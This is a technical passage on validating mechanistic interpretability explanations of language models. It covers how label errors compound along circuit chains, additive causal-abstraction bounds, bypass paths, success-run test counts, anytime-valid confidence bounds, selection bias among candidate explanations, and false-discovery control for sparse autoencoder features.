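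### The additive bound and its conditions

The limits from Rischel and Weichwald and from Zennaro and colleagues use worst-case errors, which a single odd intervention can push close to the maximum. In July 2026, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues proved a similar limit for an average. Their causal abstraction error (CAE) is the average difference between a detailed model and a coarse one over a sample of interventions. For a detailed model *A*, a middle model *B* and a coarse model *C*,

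CAE(*A*, *C*) ≤ CAE(*A*, *B*) + CAE(*B*, *C*)

For a circuit, *A* could be the network of features, *B* the labelled supernodes and *C* the story. If the supernodes summarize the features with an error of 0.05, and the story summarizes the supernodes with an error of 0.10, the story's error relative to the features is at most 0.15. If the supernodes summarize the features perfectly, the story's error relative to the features equals its error relative to the supernodes. The features come from a dictionary that only approximates the network, so a full calculation needs another term for the dictionary's error.

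The result holds under several conditions:

- The translation from *A* to *C* has to be the translation from *A* to *B* followed by the one from *B* to *C*.
- The measure of difference has to be total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.
- The interventions at the different levels have to match. If researchers translate the interventions they use to test the story into interventions on supernodes, the results should follow the same distribution as the interventions they use to test the supernodes.

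The last condition is easy to break. Suppose a researcher tests the supernodes only by swapping Texas and California, but tests the story on all fifty states. The supernodes' low average error gives no information about the other 48 states, so the sum of their errors no longer limits the story's error.

Under KL divergence, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues have to add a term that can grow with the square root of the error between *B* and *C*, and assume that the probabilities under *A* and *B* never differ by more than a fixed factor. If the error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so the extra term can be much larger than the errors themselves.

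All three levels must also be causal models that predict the results of interventions, so someone has to turn the labels and the story into formal hypotheses before the calculation can start.

### From stacks to paths

The additive bound covers descriptions of the whole computation at different levels of detail. The steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin are parts of one description at a single level, so the bound applies to them only by analogy.

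Rischel and Weichwald prove a separate limit on error for processes that run one after another. Measured by their distance, the error of the whole sequence is at most the sum of the worst-case errors of its steps, so three steps with worst-case errors of 0.1 each give at most 0.3. This matches the middle column of the sensitivity table, since no later step can enlarge an error. But the proof assumes that each step depends only on the result of the previous one.

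Circuits often break that assumption. Zennaro and colleagues show that two links can each pass their tests perfectly even though the path they form is wrong, because the real system contains a direct connection that bypasses the middle variable. As an invented example, let *X* be a coin toss, let *Y* copy *X*, and let *Z* be 1 if *X* and *Y* differ and 0 if they match. The explanation is the chain *X* → *Y* → *Z*, with *Z* described as a coin toss whatever the value of *Y*.

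| What the researcher sets | What happens | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | *Y* copies *X* | *Y* copies *X* |
| *Y*, leaving *X* to chance | *Z* is 1 half the time | *Z* is 1 half the time |
| *X*, leaving *Y* to copy it | *Z* is always 0 | *Z* is 1 half the time |

The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is the same kind of bypass. Even if the city-to-state and state-to-answer links both pass their tests, a researcher should still change the city and check the answer.

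Testing causes separately can fail in a similar way. Zennaro and colleagues prove that an explanation can be exact when a researcher sets either of two causes alone but wrong when both are set together. For the Dallas circuit, separate tests of "Texas" and "capital" don't guarantee the right prediction when a researcher replaces both, for instance with the features for California and for a request for the state's largest city.

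Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter standard that would avoid these problems. The usual standard requires a coarse model to give the right results for whole questions, such as the effect of an intervention on the output. Theirs also requires each mechanism in the coarse model to correspond to a particular arrangement of mechanisms in the detailed one. If every link in a circuit account met this standard exactly, the links would combine into a correct whole. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet it.

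### How to measure the accumulation

None of the studies discussed so far measures how label errors accumulate as an account gets longer. The closest result is the growing mismatch between Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model and the real network, but that mismatch comes from the dictionary and would remain even if every label were perfect. HYVE's circuits have known labels but are too short to show much accumulation.

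A direct experiment could start with compiled programs that contain chains of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. All the chains should use the same mixture of operations, because otherwise accuracy might fall only because longer programs contain harder steps. Retraining the networks, as Gupta and colleagues did, would make their weights more natural. An annotator would then label every node and draw the arrows, and the researchers would compare the labels and arrows with the program.

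For each length, the researchers would report the share of correct labels, the share of fully correct accounts, and how often two labels in the same account were both wrong. If 90% of labels were right but far more than 35% of ten-label accounts were fully correct, errors would be clustering in the same accounts. About 100 five-label accounts should usually be enough to distinguish the 59% fully correct that independence predicts from the 72% in the invented example of shared misunderstandings.

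A second condition would test whether the clustering comes from a shared annotator or context. Different models would label the nodes of each circuit, with every label written in a fresh context and without seeing the others. If individual labels were as accurate as before but fewer accounts were fully correct, the shared annotator or context probably caused much of the clustering.

The researchers could also replace one label in a correct account with a near miss, such as "Southern states" for "Texas", and ask a reader to predict the results of interventions. The drop in accuracy would show how much the reader's predictions depend on that label. Repeating this at each position in the chain would show whether early errors reduce accuracy more than late ones.

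Ordinary language models have no program to compare with, but a reader could run a simpler test by using the account to predict what an intervention does one, two and three steps later. On the Dallas prompt, the reader could predict which state supernode becomes active after a researcher swaps the city, and then which capital the model names. If accuracy is 90% after one step, the product rule gives 81% after two and 73% after three. A slower decline would suggest that errors cluster or that later steps can be right despite earlier errors. A faster decline could mean that the account leaves out a path, or that its links hold only when a researcher tests them separately.

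## Finding the wrong label, and how many tests it takes

When an account makes a wrong prediction, a tester can find the faulty part by checking each label alone, then each link between neighbouring nodes, then longer and longer stretches of the chain.

In an invented example, a model completes "The first letter of the capital of the state containing Oakland is" with "S". The account is a chain of five nodes, labelled "city", "state", "capital", "first letter" and "say that letter". The tester replaces Sacramento with Austin at the "capital" node and expects "A", but the model still answers "S".

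The tester checks the labels by reading each node on 100 prompts and comparing its value with its label. Each of the five labels holds on at least 97 prompts. The tester checks a link by inserting a value from another prompt at one node and reading the next node, and checks a stretch by replacing the city and reading a node further along. If the links fail independently, the expected success rate for a stretch is the product of its links' success rates.

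| Replaced | Read | Expected from the single links | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | state | n/a | 98% |
| state | capital | n/a | 97% |
| capital | first letter | n/a | 6% |
| first letter | say that letter | n/a | 98% |
| city | capital | 95% | 95% |
| city | first letter | 6% | 94% |
| city | say that letter | 6% | 93% |

The third row locates the fault, and the last two show its kind. A stretch that needs all its links can't score higher than its weakest link, as *Odds Law* (2026) proves for chains in which no later step hides an earlier error. Here the stretch scores 94% and its weakest link 6%, so the letter must depend on the city by a route that avoids the capital node. The tester can replace the state while holding the capital node at Sacramento. If the letter still changes, the account needs a different arrow, perhaps from the state directly to the letter or through a second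 copy of the capital. The label "capital" was right, and a tester who only swapped cities would have given this account 93%.

A stretch can also fail more often than the sum of its links' failure rates. Three links that work 98%, 97% and 98% of the time have failure rates that add up to 7%, so together they should work at least 93% of the time. If the stretch works only 80% of the time, the links probably work with the clean values the tester inserts but not with the values that earlier steps produce.

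The best places to test are usually in the middle of the chain. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) swapped the outputs of the name movers in the indirect-object circuit and got the predicted answer at least 98.5% of the time in all three networks it compared, including the unmodified GPT-2, but swapping at the earlier heads that feed the name movers distinguished the networks better. Prompts that the model gets wrong are also useful, because most of the circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reproduced a model's correct answers much better than its particular mistakes.

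### Parts that fail on some inputs

A link that works 6% of the time is plainly wrong, but one that works 78% of the time may be right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) connect two inputs when swaps in both directions give the predicted results. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

One test used GPT-2 Small, trained to compute "(A and B) or C", to check whether one location in the network held the final answer. Swaps there succeeded about 78% of the time. In the group where they worked, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer was the same as C. The location held C, and the label "answer" looked right whenever "A and B" was false.

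A high score within a group can be misleading, though. For directions in Llama 3.1 8B that were supposed to carry a city's language, swaps succeeded 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time between two English-speaking cities and between two Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping "English" for "English" shouldn't change anything, so directions with no effect would also score well on these swaps.

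### Whether the next step can use the result

Chen, Zhang and Feng (*Latent Assembly*, November 2026) tested whether one operation can use the predicted output state of the previous operation. For each operation, they fitted a separate rule that predicts the output state from the input state. They fed the first rule's prediction into the second rule, wrote the result into the model, and checked whether the model then produced the answer that the combined program implies. They never replaced a predicted intermediate state with a real one.

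The first tests used compiled transformers that track a square through two turns or flips. The method got all 80 test cases right. Reversing the order of the two operations gave the right result for all four pairs in which order doesn't matter and for none of the six in which it does.

A predicted state could pass this test even if the model normally gets the same information from somewhere else. To control for this, Chen and colleagues compared compiled networks that behave identically. In the MEDIATED version, the second operation reads the intermediate value at the tested location. In BYPASS, the decoy, it reads a duplicate. Changing the value at the tested location had the intended effect in 64 of 64 cases in MEDIATED and 0 of 64 in BYPASS. The capital node in the invented example may be a similar decoy, holding the right value where no later operation reads it.

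The decoys show that the intervention can detect a bypass when researchers already know whether one exists. They don't know this for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, so in those models they swapped only the directions they believed the next operation reads. This switched the model's answer 89% to 99% of the time, while swapping everything except those directions switched it at most 0.6% of the time.

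They also used a swap to test three possible labels for an intermediate state. In the first prompt, the question is what Alice's job is, and the answer is "doctor". The second prompt has a different table, in which Alice is a lawyer who lives in Lima, and the question is which city Bob lives in. Copying the state from the first prompt into the second could produce "doctor" if the state holds the answer, "lawyer" if it holds a person and a question, or "Lima" if it holds only which record to read. Qwen and Gemma always output "Lima", and Llama 3.1 8B did so 83% of the time.

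A failed link test doesn't always mean the link is missing. Copying one operation's raw activations into another never worked, because the two operations encode values differently. When the researchers translated the activations first, the three links they tested worked 84% to 95% of the time.

Joining three operations made it possible to divide the remaining errors among them. The task was to retrieve a sensor reading, add a correction and compare the sum with a threshold. Qwen's chain was always right when the sum and the threshold differed, but it was right on only 42% of the 50 questions in which they were equal. Supplying the true reading raised this to 52%, and giving the comparison step its own normal input state raised it to 70%. So about 30 of the 58 missing percentage points come from comparison, 18 from addition and 10 from retrieval, though 10 points is only five questions.

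Longer chains did better than the single steps suggest. Given an exact input, each step returned the exact value 86% to 94% of the time. At those rates, eight exact additions in a row would happen only 30% to 61% of the time, yet chains of ten operations gave the right answer in 85% of cases where the numbers differed. The last step only has to determine which number is larger, so many small errors presumably don't change the answer. These experiments show that the links can work, but they don't show that the model runs the whole chain by itself, because an outside program carried the values from one operation to the next.

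### Counting the tests

Suppose an account with five labels should hold on 90% of the inputs it covers. If the labels fail independently and each holds on a share *r* of inputs, then

*r*⁵ = 0.9, so *r* = 0.9^(1/5) = 0.979

or about 98%. The same 98% is enough without independence, because five failure rates of 2% add up to at most 10%.

If a label holds on only 98% of inputs, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability 0.98ⁿ. To keep the chance of such a lucky run at 5% or less, the tester needs

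0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

which means 149 tests without a failure. Quality engineers call this rule the success run theorem. Jose (2023) gives the example of 59 tests without a failure to show 95% reliability with 95% confidence.

Five labels give five chances of a lucky run. Dividing the 5% allowance equally leaves 1% for each label, and ln 0.01 / ln 0.98 = 227.9, so each label needs 228 tests. The table compares this with other claims about the same account.

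| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| One label holds on 98% of inputs | 149 |
| Five labels each hold on 98% | 228 each, 1,140 in total |
| Five labels and four links each hold on 99% | 517 each, 4,653 in total |
| All five labels hold together on 90% | 29 inputs, with every label checked on each |

The approach in the last row needs far fewer tests because it tests the joint claim directly. Separate tests make sense when the labels need different inputs, or when the same nodes will appear in other accounts.

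Requiring a label to pass every test also rejects many good labels. A label that holds on 99% of inputs has a 10% chance of passing 228 tests. Even if all five labels hold on 99.9% of inputs, the chance that they all pass 228 tests each is 32%. A tester can instead decide beforehand to allow one failure, which raises the number of tests needed for a single label from 149 to 236.

The 98% is the share of inputs on which one label holds, and the 95% describes how rarely the procedure passes a label that falls short. Neither is the probability that a label is true. The *p* in the product rule is a third quantity, the chance that a label chosen from many is correct.

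Suppose an annotator writes 100 labels, and 80 are right. Of the 20 wrong labels, 15 fail the tests, but five match their nodes on every prompt in the test set. For example, the label "Southern states" would match a "Texas" node if no prompt mentioned another Southern state. If all the right labels pass, 85 labels remain, and 80 of them (94%) are right. Running ten times as many tests on the same kinds of prompts would leave that figure at 94%, and raising it would require different kinds of prompts.

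### Stopping early and chasing failures

These counts require the tester to fix the number of tests in advance. In practice, people watch the results, stop when the score looks good, and look for more cases like the ones that failed. In July 2026, a statistical method made room for both habits. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, puts bounds on

θ = average of *Y*(*X*, *I*)

where *X* is an input, *I* is an intervention, and *Y* is a score from 0 to 1, such as 1 when the network does what the account predicts. The tester must state which inputs and interventions the average covers, and how often each occurs.

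An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable at one chosen sample size. If the tester checks it repeatedly, it has many chances to be wrong. Asiaee produces a range after every test, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true average. The simplest version gives the range after test *n* an error allowance of

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²)

These allowances add up to 5% over all *n*, so the tester can stop at any point and trust the latest range. But the range is wider as a result. After 1,000 tests, it is about ±9.5 percentage points, more than twice as wide as the ±4.3 for the corresponding interval at a fixed sample size.

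A second version uses imaginary bets and needs far fewer tests when the results are consistent. For every possible average *m*, a bettor starts with one unit of money. Each test multiplies that money by

1 + λ(*Y* − *m*)

where the bettor chooses λ, between −½ and ½, before seeing the result. If *m* is the true average, the game is fair, and the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore rule out *m* as soon as its bettor gets there.

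If every test passes and *m* is 0.9, each pass multiplies the money by at most 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 1.05, so reaching 20 takes at least 62 passes. In Asiaee's experiments, a perfect match needed 64 tests to show at least 90% agreement, slightly more than 62 because the bets start at zero. A plan fixed in advance needs 29 tests. For 98% agreement, the numbers are about 302 and 149, so the freedom to stop early roughly doubles the number of tests.

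Adaptive testing needs a further correction, because concentrating on failures would otherwise make the account look worse than it is. Asiaee weights each result by how often its intervention should occur, divided by how often the tester chose it. If Texas swaps make up 2% of the stated interventions but 20% of the tests, each Texas result gets a weight of one tenth. The tester has to choose each test before seeing its result, and has to keep drawing some tests from the original mixture so that no weight becomes too large.

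The first experiment compared a small network that recognizes handwritten digits with simplified versions of it. In each intervention, every hidden unit that a version kept had a set probability of being swapped. At a probability of 10%, a version that kept half of a layer's 512 units agreed with the original 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to show at least 90% agreement, and the simpler method needed 1,141. At a probability of 50%, agreement fell to 69%, so a score means little without a list of the interventions used.

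The second experiment used circuits that identify indirect objects in GPT-2 Small. Restoring the activations of the 13-head circuit recovered an estimated 97% of the model's performance, and 357 tests were enough to show that it recovered at least 95%. A three-head circuit recovered 96% and needed 840 tests. Both circuits pass the 95% standard, so passing it doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

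Adaptive testing was valid but didn't reduce the number of tests needed. Asiaee compared a sampler that learned from past failures with random sampling, using five runs of each. The adaptive sampler needed a median of 118 tests to show that a poor simplification was below 70%, while random sampling needed 88. The adaptive sampler needed 3,800 tests to show that a borderline simplification was above 90%, while random sampling needed 1,217.

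Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem and can't establish whether the score measures the right thing. In the invented example, the method would eventually confirm that about 93% of city swaps work, even though the arrow from capital to letter is wrong.

### Picking the best story

A bound that allows for checking one account repeatedly doesn't cover a search through many accounts. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) makes this distinction for particle physics, where researchers look for a signal in many places at once.

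Suppose a language model writes 20 explanations of a circuit, each of which correctly predicts 80% of interventions, and a tester tries each one on a separate set of 50 interventions. Each explanation has about a 5% chance of scoring 90% or more by chance, but the probability that at least one of the 20 does is about 63%. If the tester reports only the highest score, readers will see around 90% for an explanation whose true accuracy is 80%.

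The accounts usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected exaggeration, which on fresh selection data is

(1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is how far the best candidate typically scores above the average, in units of σ, and *h*² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. For 20 candidates, κ is about 1.87. If *h*² is 0.5, half of the winner's lead over the average is noise.

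The simplest remedy is to choose the best-scoring account on one set of interventions and score it again on another. Showing 98% reliability then takes 149 new tests without a failure, however many candidates there were. Otherwise, the tester can divide the error allowance among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each needs 297 tests without a failure, and with 1,000, each needs 491.

Fresh tests protect against luck but not against a questionable choice of analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* ran 15,840 combinations of settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, and 7,561 of them produced a claim about the circuit. Two randomly chosen claims differed 73% of the time. The most common claim (41%) placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in late layers. Some of the disagreement was about the circuit's size, but 27% of pairs with equal-sized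 circuits still disagreed about which layers mattered most.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard methods found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If the best of 20 explanations of a random network scores 85%, a score of 90% on the trained network is much less impressive.

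### False discoveries among features

The same problem arises earlier, when an annotator searches thousands of features for ones that belong in the explanation. Allowing no mistakes would exclude many useful features, so statisticians often limit the false discovery rate instead. This is the average share of selections that are false.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this idea in November 2025 to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. He took the 512 most active of a dictionary's 32,768 features and looked for those related to whether a film review was positive. For each feature, he generated a fake counterpart, called a knockoff, with similar correlations to the other features but no information of its own about the reviews. A single classifier then received both sets, and each feature got the score

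*W* = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

A feature with no real connection to the reviews should lose to its knockoff as often as it wins. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to chance. Enkhbayar chose the lowest cutoff *t* for which

(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

and kept 129 features. At most 11 features can have lost to their knockoffs by as large a margin, since 12 would have broken the limit.

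Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the features he examined are noise or spurious, but missing the cutoff doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. The 10% limit is also an average over repeated studies, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for these 129 features. The limit depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features, and Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor match for features that are usually zero.

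The larger limitation is that a feature can be related to the reviews without affecting what the model writes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such correlations generally don't determine the effect of an intervention. In one example, which they picked after seeing the results, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

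Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's score. Predictions based on correlations were right only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature, were right 91% to 97% of the time. An annotator could use false-discovery control to shorten the list of candidates, but would still need an intervention to support a label saying that a feature affects the output.
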